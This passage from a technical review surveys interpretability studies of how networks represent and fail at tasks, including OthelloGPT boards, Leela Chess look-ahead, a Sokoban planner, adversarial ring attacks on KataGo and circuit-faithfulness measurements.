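| Positions where it lost over 90% of its probability | 34% | 8% |
| Positions where it lost over 99% of its probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as about five to ten times stronger for the matching pattern. This holds only for the largest losses, and the average fall was only twice as large. In about two-thirds of the positions with the matching pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other neurons must also have supported it.

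The trees also take the true board as input, so they can explain how the network gets from a board to legal moves better than how it works out the board. The neurons that fit rules best were in layers 5 and 6, and the layers that build the board were harder to describe. Singh and colleagues mention circuits, found by another researcher, that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow such rules.

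### Seven models with similar boards

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reach a more favourable conclusion about whether models learn an internal board. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent when predicting the next move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3–6 percent.

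The researchers then looked for a linear map that turns one model's activations into another's. After mapping, the activations were 69 to 97 percent similar, depending on the pair of models, the method and the type of games. They consider this more direct evidence than probes provide that the models learned an internal representation of the board.

The comparison shows that different models learn related representations, but not that those representations are correct. Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still chose an illegal move between 24 and 38 percent of the time. Models can also share a representation of the board but update it with different rules, or share the same faulty rules. So these results don't conflict with the evidence for local rules in OthelloGPT.

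### Two tests for a hidden map

A network can predict legal moves without a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the discs, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

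To detect such failures, they treat the world as a finite automaton, the kind of machine that computes parity with the flip rule, and look at whole continuations instead of single moves. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step at least a 1 percent probability. There are two tests:

- **Compression:** two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. The score is the share of cases in which the network treats them alike.
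- **Distinction:** two sequences that lead to different states should allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network recognises, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

Suppose column 3 has room for five more discs on one board and ten on another. Dropping six discs there is legal only on the second board, but the random program accepts it on both, so its recall is zero.

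Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

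All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and linear probes could usually recover the current intersection from their activations. The first network found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination. To force detours, the researchers then replaced the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

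| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The networks trained on shortest routes were brittle. Their training data contained no wrong turns, so a detour produced a kind of sequence they had not been trained on. The random-walk network was trained on wandering routes. It also had three times as many training routes as the network trained on altered distances, and about thirty times as many as the one trained on true shortest routes, so variety may not be the only reason it did better.

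The network's compression score of 50 percent is low compared with its success with detours, partly because the test is strict. For each pair of routes, the test samples 30 continuations of one route, and the network fails if it rejects any of them after the other. The same network scored 100 percent on a version that compared only the next turn.

However, the map implied by the model's routes had many impossible streets, including some that passed over others. Vafa and colleagues drew the map by adding a street only when a route could not fit the real one. Random errors alone did not explain the impossible streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

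### Random games and championship games

The same tests gave very different results for two versions of OthelloGPT. Li and colleagues had trained one on random games and the other on about 110,000 championship games. The championship network chose an illegal move about 5 percent of the time. In the tests by Vafa and colleagues, the random-game network scored 98 percent on compression and 100 percent on distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0 and 27 percent.

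In Othello, a forced detour replaces the network's move with another legal one. Without detours, the network trained on random games and the one trained on championship games both completed legal games. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves at random, the random-game network still completed 97 percent of its games legally, but the championship network completed only 5 percent.

The championship network was trained on far fewer games, which could explain part of the gap. Strong players also make a narrower range of moves, so a network can predict championship games well with a less complete model of the board. Consistent with this, Yuan and Søgaard's models made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random ones after training on 20,000 games of either type.

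Lin and colleagues found the rule for A4 in the random-game network. This network's rules are local and sometimes wrong, but together they handle nearly every game, even after forced detours. A bag of heuristics is therefore not necessarily brittle, at least when training covers the possible inputs as widely as random games do. It is still not a complete algorithm, because at an error rate of 0.01 percent per move, we would expect an illegal prediction in about one in 170 games of 60 moves, whereas a short program that follows the rules makes none.

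### Planets and the law of gravity

OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network also uses the underlying state when it learns a new task. Its method, the inductive bias probe, trains the network further on small datasets whose answers depend only on that state. If the network has learned the state, it should give the same answers for inputs that share a state and distinguish inputs with different states.

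Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error). A planet's next position depends on the masses and on its position and velocity relative to the sun, but the network did not generalize based on these quantities.

The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

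F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit them found a different and meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

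On this test, the transformer trained on 20 million Othello games treated identical boards alike about as often as an untrained network did, and was worse at telling different boards apart. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network of another design to write out the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that networks often recover only as much of the board as they need to find those moves.

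The network may represent the board without relying on it to generalize to a new task, which would reconcile this result with the linear probes, which recover nearly the whole board. A linear probe is trained on many games to find one specific quantity, while the inductive bias probe measures what the whole network does after a small amount of further training.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens with random starting vectors, so it had to learn from data which positions are close together. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token embeddings only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network can't calculate gravity without measuring distances accurately.

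The researchers trained new transformers on simpler data, with a single planet and exact coordinates. They added noise to the inputs during training to stop small errors from building up. What a probe could then read depended on how many past positions the network received:

| Past positions | Force (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

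Liu and colleagues call the network given 100 positions Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse, the shape Kepler used to describe orbits, and continue the curve. They call the network given two positions Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy does not favor the force law when a long history is available. An ellipse is also a correct description of a single planet's orbit around a sun, and is partial only for a wider task, such as finding the force.

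The evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than the R² of 0.999 suggests. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two already has most of the information a probe needs to read the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues did not alter the network's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed to match. They also did not repeat the test of learning a new task, so their reply identifies a likely cause of the failure but doesn't show that the new networks would pass that test.

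### What the tests can detect

The A4 rule in OthelloGPT shows how most of these tests can miss a faulty rule. Later layers usually correct its mistakes, so a probe applied there finds the right board. Directly changing the internal board bypasses the rule. The compression and distinction tests detect a wrong square only if it changes which continuations the network accepts, and many do not. The inductive bias probe could show that the network generalizes badly to a new task, but not which rule is responsible. Lin and colleagues found the missing check only by tracing the neuron and its inputs.

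A high average accuracy can also hide errors on many boards. If a probe reads 99.6 percent of squares correctly and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only about 77 percent of boards. Some of those mistakes may come from the probe and others from the network, and the probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which are which.

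## Planning in chess, Sokoban and Go networks

OthelloGPT only had to predict legal moves. A network that plays to win has to pick good ones, and whether a move is good often depends on what happens several turns later. Conventional chess programs search by trying out moves, replies and further moves, then comparing the resulting positions. A network that chooses a move in a single pass might have learned to do something similar internally, or it might just recognise patterns that usually call for a certain move, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once.

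### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, combines that network with a search program. The network gives every legal move a probability, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

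The researchers tested Leela on puzzles with a single winning move. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player considers the rook move that follows. To make it less likely that Leela was relying on simple patterns, the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. This left about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles.

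For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move. If p is the move's probability,

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers compared this with the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the square where the winning move lands. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

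One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up move's square to the immediate move's square, here from h4 to g6. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for each board position. Setting only the weight that links the two moves' squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

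Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 29 such heads for rooks, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. They then blocked the information flowing from the follow-up's square through the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up. In 60 percent of the puzzles with a longer winning line, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to work out what a rook would attack from h4 before the rook gets there. A probe also identified the follow-up's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

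These interventions are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves. They don't show that it performs a full search, because the researchers followed only one line of play and did not work out the exact procedure. The puzzles were also specially selected, and in 83 percent of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the winning move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

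Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The evidence was weaker for later moves, and the fourth seems to be near the network's limit. The same head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later squares, but its importance depended on the kind of position. In short puzzles, it was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. When the opponent instead replied on a different square, no single head had much effect.

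Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely, as we would expect if the network compares the two. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or elaborate pattern matching. Leela has at best a partial version of search, because it reuses a mechanism at several distances but only for some kinds of position, while a general search would apply the same steps to every kind.

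### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network can also find the right move internally but play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised November 2026) used the logit lens to find Leela's top move at each layer. The standard lens doesn't suit Leela, which rescales the residual stream after every attention and MLP layer, so they switched off the output of all later layers but kept the rescaling.

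The moves improve with depth, though not steadily. Used as players, the intermediate layers rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,670 at layer 13, the last but one, and 2,268 at the final output. In one puzzle that requires a knight sacrifice, the top move changed several times:

| Layer | Most likely move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Knight sacrifice (correct) | 27% |
| 9 | Queen check that loses the queen | 49% |
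| 11 | Knight sacrifice | 39% |
| 12 | Rook move | 52% |
| Output | Knight sacrifice | 88% |

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played, so in these puzzles Leela can finish the winning line if someone else makes the first move.

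An intermediate layer might land on the correct move by luck, or through a crude preference for captures. To find out whether look-ahead was involved, the researchers repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the follow-up's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6 percent of them it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095.
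- Probes read the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these positions. The effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability, which left less room for it to fall. To connect look-ahead to the intermediate answers more directly, the researchers took forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the one attention weight took the move out of first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the others, look-ahead may have used additional routes, or simpler rules may have favoured the same move.

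In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention layer, and only the final MLP layer displaces it. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move in 68.3 percent of them.

To measure this shift, the researchers borrowed scores for properties such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each layer they calculated

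preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the score)

Suppose a layer gives a probability of 70 percent to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30 percent to a sacrifice that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is the average change weighted by these probabilities, 7 − 6 = 1. If the next layer changes the probabilities to 90 and 10 percent, the preference rises to 9 − 2 = 7. On average over many positions, the early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

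To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by calculating the direction in its activations that most increases a preference, then adding or subtracting it. Reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats at layer 13 recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6 percent to about 92.4 percent. Steering along random directions helped much less.

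However, steering also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it does more than recover solutions that an earlier layer had found. It may work partly by making the network favor riskier moves, which helps on puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The result is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the forgetting, but weaker evidence that look-ahead had found each of the recovered solutions.

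Training most likely did not include these positions, and the training objective itself does not seem to be at fault. Developers train Leela's network to match the share of attention that the search program gives each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent on average, so training on these positions would have penalised the network's answers. The network's preference for safe moves is sensible in most games but wrong in these rare positions.

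In a forgotten puzzle, the network computes support for the right move, but other contributions outweigh it. For example, if look-ahead adds 3 to the logit of a sacrifice and the preference for safety adds 4 to the logit of a quiet move, the network plays the quiet move. A researcher who had traced only the look-ahead would correctly describe part of the network but predict the wrong move. This failure differs from a missing step, as in long addition without the carry, which never computes the right tens digit and so leaves later steps nothing to recover. It can also be repaired differently, by weakening the competing preference without teaching the network anything new.

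### How a network plans in Sokoban

Jenner and colleagues did not work out how Leela builds its look-ahead. Researchers have a much fuller account of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network received rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. Its training levels had four boxes on a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge.

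The network is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these grids with kernels, which are small blocks of weights that calculate a square's new value from the old values on and around it. Each kernel's weights are the same for every square.

Of the 96 channels, 59 store planned movements. A high value in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right. A box-down channel is active on the box's square and the one below it. A box-right channel is active on the next square down, where the path turns, and on the square to the right of that. The network builds such a plan as follows:

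1. Kernels that read the board activate a few squares beside the boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend these short paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue straight on have larger weights than those that turn, so paths turn mainly when they can't go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels, which stop a path from running through them.
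4. If a path reaches a dead end, the same extension kernels carry the negative values back along it and weaken it, so that an alternative can grow.
5. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. The direction with the strongest activation wins.
6. The network copies the planned pushes into channels for the player's own steps, and a further set of channels picks out the next one.

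Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Separate long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is over, so that the two don't suppress each other.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this pruning on a large board. A path that began at the target continued past the correct turn, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative values spread back from there, the path weakened, and the network found the other route. When the researchers made the values at the last wall positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same intervention stopped a path from weakening in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other roles, such as in the competition between directions.

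To test whether the 59 channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what each channel carried over from one move to the next, so the network had to recompute it from the board. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers edited the channels for box and player movements to make the network take a different action they had chosen, it took that action 88.1 percent of the time.

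This account is incomplete. The researchers could not find a clear meaning for 21 channels, or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another and why moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly. They did find the same main parts in four other networks trained from different starting weights, so the planner is not specific to one training run.

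### Plans that fade with distance

The extension kernels apply the same rule on every square, so in principle they could build a path of any length. In practice, the activations fade as a path grows, and on large boards the network can't extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. It can solve a level made of zigzag corridors up to 15 × 15, but no larger. It can solve a level that requires it to abandon a dead end when the board is 20 × 20, but not when it is 30 × 30.

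A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every extension keeps 80 percent of the activation. Then 3.5 percent is left after 15 squares, and about 0.1 percent after 30. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each extension to 96 percent, so 29 percent would remain after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise the share to 112 percent, so the activation would grow with distance, and it would be harder for negative values from a dead end to cancel it.

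The real network is more complicated but behaves similarly. Taufeeque and colleagues report that multiplying the kernels that maintain its state by 1.2 let it solve the zigzag level up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 × 40. In the main text of their paper, they instead attribute solving a 40 × 40 level to a factor of 1.4. But their appendix shows that with 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 dead-end level gets stuck in a loop while the activations elsewhere become chaotic. The smaller factor is therefore better supported as a repair, though it also fails on much larger boards.

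The original output layers fit only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers used a small probe to read the next action on larger ones. The probe could cause some of the mistakes on larger boards, but maps of the activations show the plan itself fading.

If the network had lacked a rule for long paths, making its existing weights larger would not have supplied one. The network has all the steps for extending a path, but the signal weakens as those steps repeat. Training on 10 × 10 boards did little to reward keeping the signal strong for longer. By this report's definitions, the planner is partial because it lacks precision, and brittle because the fault appears mainly on boards larger than those in training.

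The network also does not directly measure a path's length, although every step reduces its reward. It normally finds short paths because it extends paths one square at a time and takes the one that connects first, which is usually the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues separated length from connection time by starting the network with a 13-square path and a 7-square path already drawn, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the longer path three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

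### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Strong Go programs are very good at detecting which groups are in danger, except when a group forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. An opponent can surround such a ring while the program leaves it undefended, then capture it and win the game.

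Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. At first it learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked that trick and repeated the training, it learned to capture rings.

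The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats a program far stronger than any professional by exploiting a blind spot. Human experts can copy the strategy and win without a computer's help, and it also works against other leading Go programs.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by searching over games rather than deducing it from a circuit. In response, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start 0.08 percent of training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They estimate that 64 visits, a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move, are enough for the December 2023 version to play at a superhuman level.

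| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues | 65,536 | 78% |

Every version in the table still lost about half its games or more to a retrained attacker. The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that the defence became worse between May and December 2023.

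Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each attacker it had trained against. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the final KataGo, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. This attacker won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. The last attacker in the series, which had more training, still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits.

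The ring attacks vary in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo defends against some variants better than others, which suggests that it learned to handle particular arrangements without learning a general rule.

### Why Go programs misjudge rings

The evidence about the internal cause is indirect. One proposal is that the networks judge whether a group is safe with a local rule that does not generalise to large groups. For example, each stone might pass its neighbours a count of the empty points found so far. This could work well on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the count could travel all the way round and include the same points again, making a group that is about to be captured look safe.

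KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and so might favour local rules. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of games to a retrained ring attacker. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the sole cause of this weakness, but a local rule remains a possible explanation because a transformer could learn one too.

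The researchers consider self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself, a likely remaining cause. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the mistake rarely makes either side lose and training gets almost no signal to correct it. This would explain why programs with different designs share the weakness. The experiments did not test this explanation by changing the training method, and they did not cover versions of KataGo released after May 2024.

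### Why the same remedies do not work for all three

Extra search affects Leela and KataGo differently. With enough search, the full Leela engine solves the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0 percent of them, its network rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's own choice, so the search only has to reach that position. KataGo's search also relies on its network to evaluate future positions. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe in all of them, more search does little to correct the error until the capture is close. This probably explains why the original attack still won 72 percent of games at ten million visits.

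The interventions that help are different as well:

| Network | What goes wrong | What helped | Where the remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | A preference for safe moves outweighs the correct move | Weakening that preference | Some puzzles it used to solve |
| Sokoban planner | Plans fade with distance | Slightly larger kernel weights | Much larger boards |
| KataGo | It misjudges rings of stones | Training on examples of rings | New variants of the attack |

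Researchers could choose an intervention for Leela and the Sokoban planner because they knew something about the mechanism. KataGo's developer had only examples of the failure, which don't show whether the network lacks a rule for rings or detects the danger in a middle layer and then discards it, as Leela does with sacrifices. Probing each layer for the ring's safety, then patching, could help distinguish these explanations. If the network already detects the danger, a small change to the late layers might protect it against many variants of the failure at once.

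## Failures predicted from a mechanism before they were seen

Researchers can easily fit an explanation to errors they have already seen. For example, missed carries seemed to explain why some of GPT-J's answers were ten too low, but that explanation failed when Kantamneni and Tegmark checked which sums went wrong. Researchers who state in advance which inputs will fail, and how, can't adjust the explanation to the results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a network's internals should be predictive, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

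To test a proposed mechanism fairly, a researcher has to state it first and then try inputs unlike those that led to it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine article for "doctor". If every man in the data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, a neuron that favours the masculine article could be detecting either doctors or men. To find out which, the researcher needs a sentence that separates the two, such as one about a male nurse. Inputs that are very rare in training, like the runs of consecutive integers that some sorting networks could not sort, are especially useful.

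The prediction also has to be better than a guess made without looking inside the network. Anyone could guess that a model will make more mistakes on longer inputs or on text with typos, so a mechanism that predicts only this adds nothing to that guess.

### Circuits that lose the errors

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a model's mistakes a circuit with a high faithfulness score can miss. In one task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is Anna, and the model is wrong if it gives Tom a higher logit than Anna.

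Other researchers had worked out by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, with a faithfulness of 0.956. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, the circuit gave the right name in the other 85 percent of the model's errors, so predictions based on it would have missed most of the model's failures.

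GPT-2 small makes few errors on this task, so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them and still score well. But a circuit can also reproduce errors less reliably than right answers when errors are common. Gemma 2 gave wrong answers to 38 percent of the science questions used to find its circuits, and one of those circuits reproduced 80 percent of the model's right answers but only 54 percent of its wrong ones. On some tasks, part of this gap arises because wrong answers tend to be close decisions, which any small change can reverse.

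Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the circuit that would make it reproduce the model's errors in the names task. After they added heads at 63 combinations of head and position, the circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors on new prompts, up from 14.2 percent. Its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Many errors therefore came from components that the original circuit could leave out without losing much accuracy.

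### A bracket counter that takes an average

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made mechanisms easier to find by training networks with far fewer connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that did the task well. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (dense) networks with the same training loss.

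In one task, the network has to close a list. After "[4, 7, 2" the right token is "]", and after "[[4, 7], [2, 9", a list of lists, it is "]]". The network decides between them as follows:

1. The encoding of each "[" produces a signal that marks an open bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives nearly equal weight to every position so far, so its output is the average of this signal. Later layers use the average as an estimate of the nesting depth.
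3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the head raises the logit of "]]".

If the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token, the estimate is

estimated depth = open brackets so far / tokens so far

The true depth doesn't depend on how much text there is, but this estimate does. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Estimate | Output | Right answer |
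|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Nested list with long rows | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |

The unmatched bracket in the comment has nothing to do with the list, but it raises the average above the threshold. The long rows add tokens without adding brackets, which lowers the average.

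Gao and colleagues found both errors in the real network. When a suitable comment containing a stray bracket came before a flat list, the network predicted "]]". On long nested lists it predicted "]", and these failures closely followed the fall in its signal for nesting depth. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so the weakness isn't limited to sparse training. Someone who had never looked inside the network could have guessed that long lists would be difficult, but would have had less reason to expect too few closing brackets on long lists and too many after a stray bracket.

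This network's fault is that it compares the average with a threshold that doesn't change with the length of the text. Averaging alone isn't a fault, since Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can generate nested brackets correctly even if it attends equally to every position.

A sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense network of comparable ability. Modern chips process large blocks of numbers together, and scattered zeros prevent this, so Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

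Even the small circuits each took a researcher about a day, and for the bracket counter the team removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They tested each circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average activation. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces those activations with values from other texts.

To study existing models, the team also trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to transfer the change to the dense network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This is an early result on a four-layer model.

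### Which rule will a network follow?

A researcher can also use internal patterns to predict how networks that behave alike in training will differ on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

| String | Equal numbers of "(" and ")" | Properly nested | Used in |
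|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|)) | No | No | Training |
|)( | Yes | No | Test only |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, weight decay, starting weights and order of training examples. All got at least 99 percent of ordinary strings right. On the test strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent, as the nesting rule implies. Many others rejected some, but fewer than 90 percent.

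On the test strings, eighteen one-layer networks followed a third rule, accepting any string that began with "(". They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it would accept about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit from early in training survived, and that the rest of the network overrode it only on familiar inputs. All eighteen were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits.

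To predict which networks would follow the nesting rule, the researchers looked at attention on ordinary strings. The running depth of a string is the number of "(" so far minus the number of ")". For "())(" it goes 1, 0, −1, 0, and any value below zero means the string is not properly nested. At the end of a string, some heads gave positions with negative depth either more or less attention than the rest.

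Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68 percent had such a head. But rejecting more than half of the strings is a low standard for following a rule, and most two-layer networks leaned towards nesting anyway.

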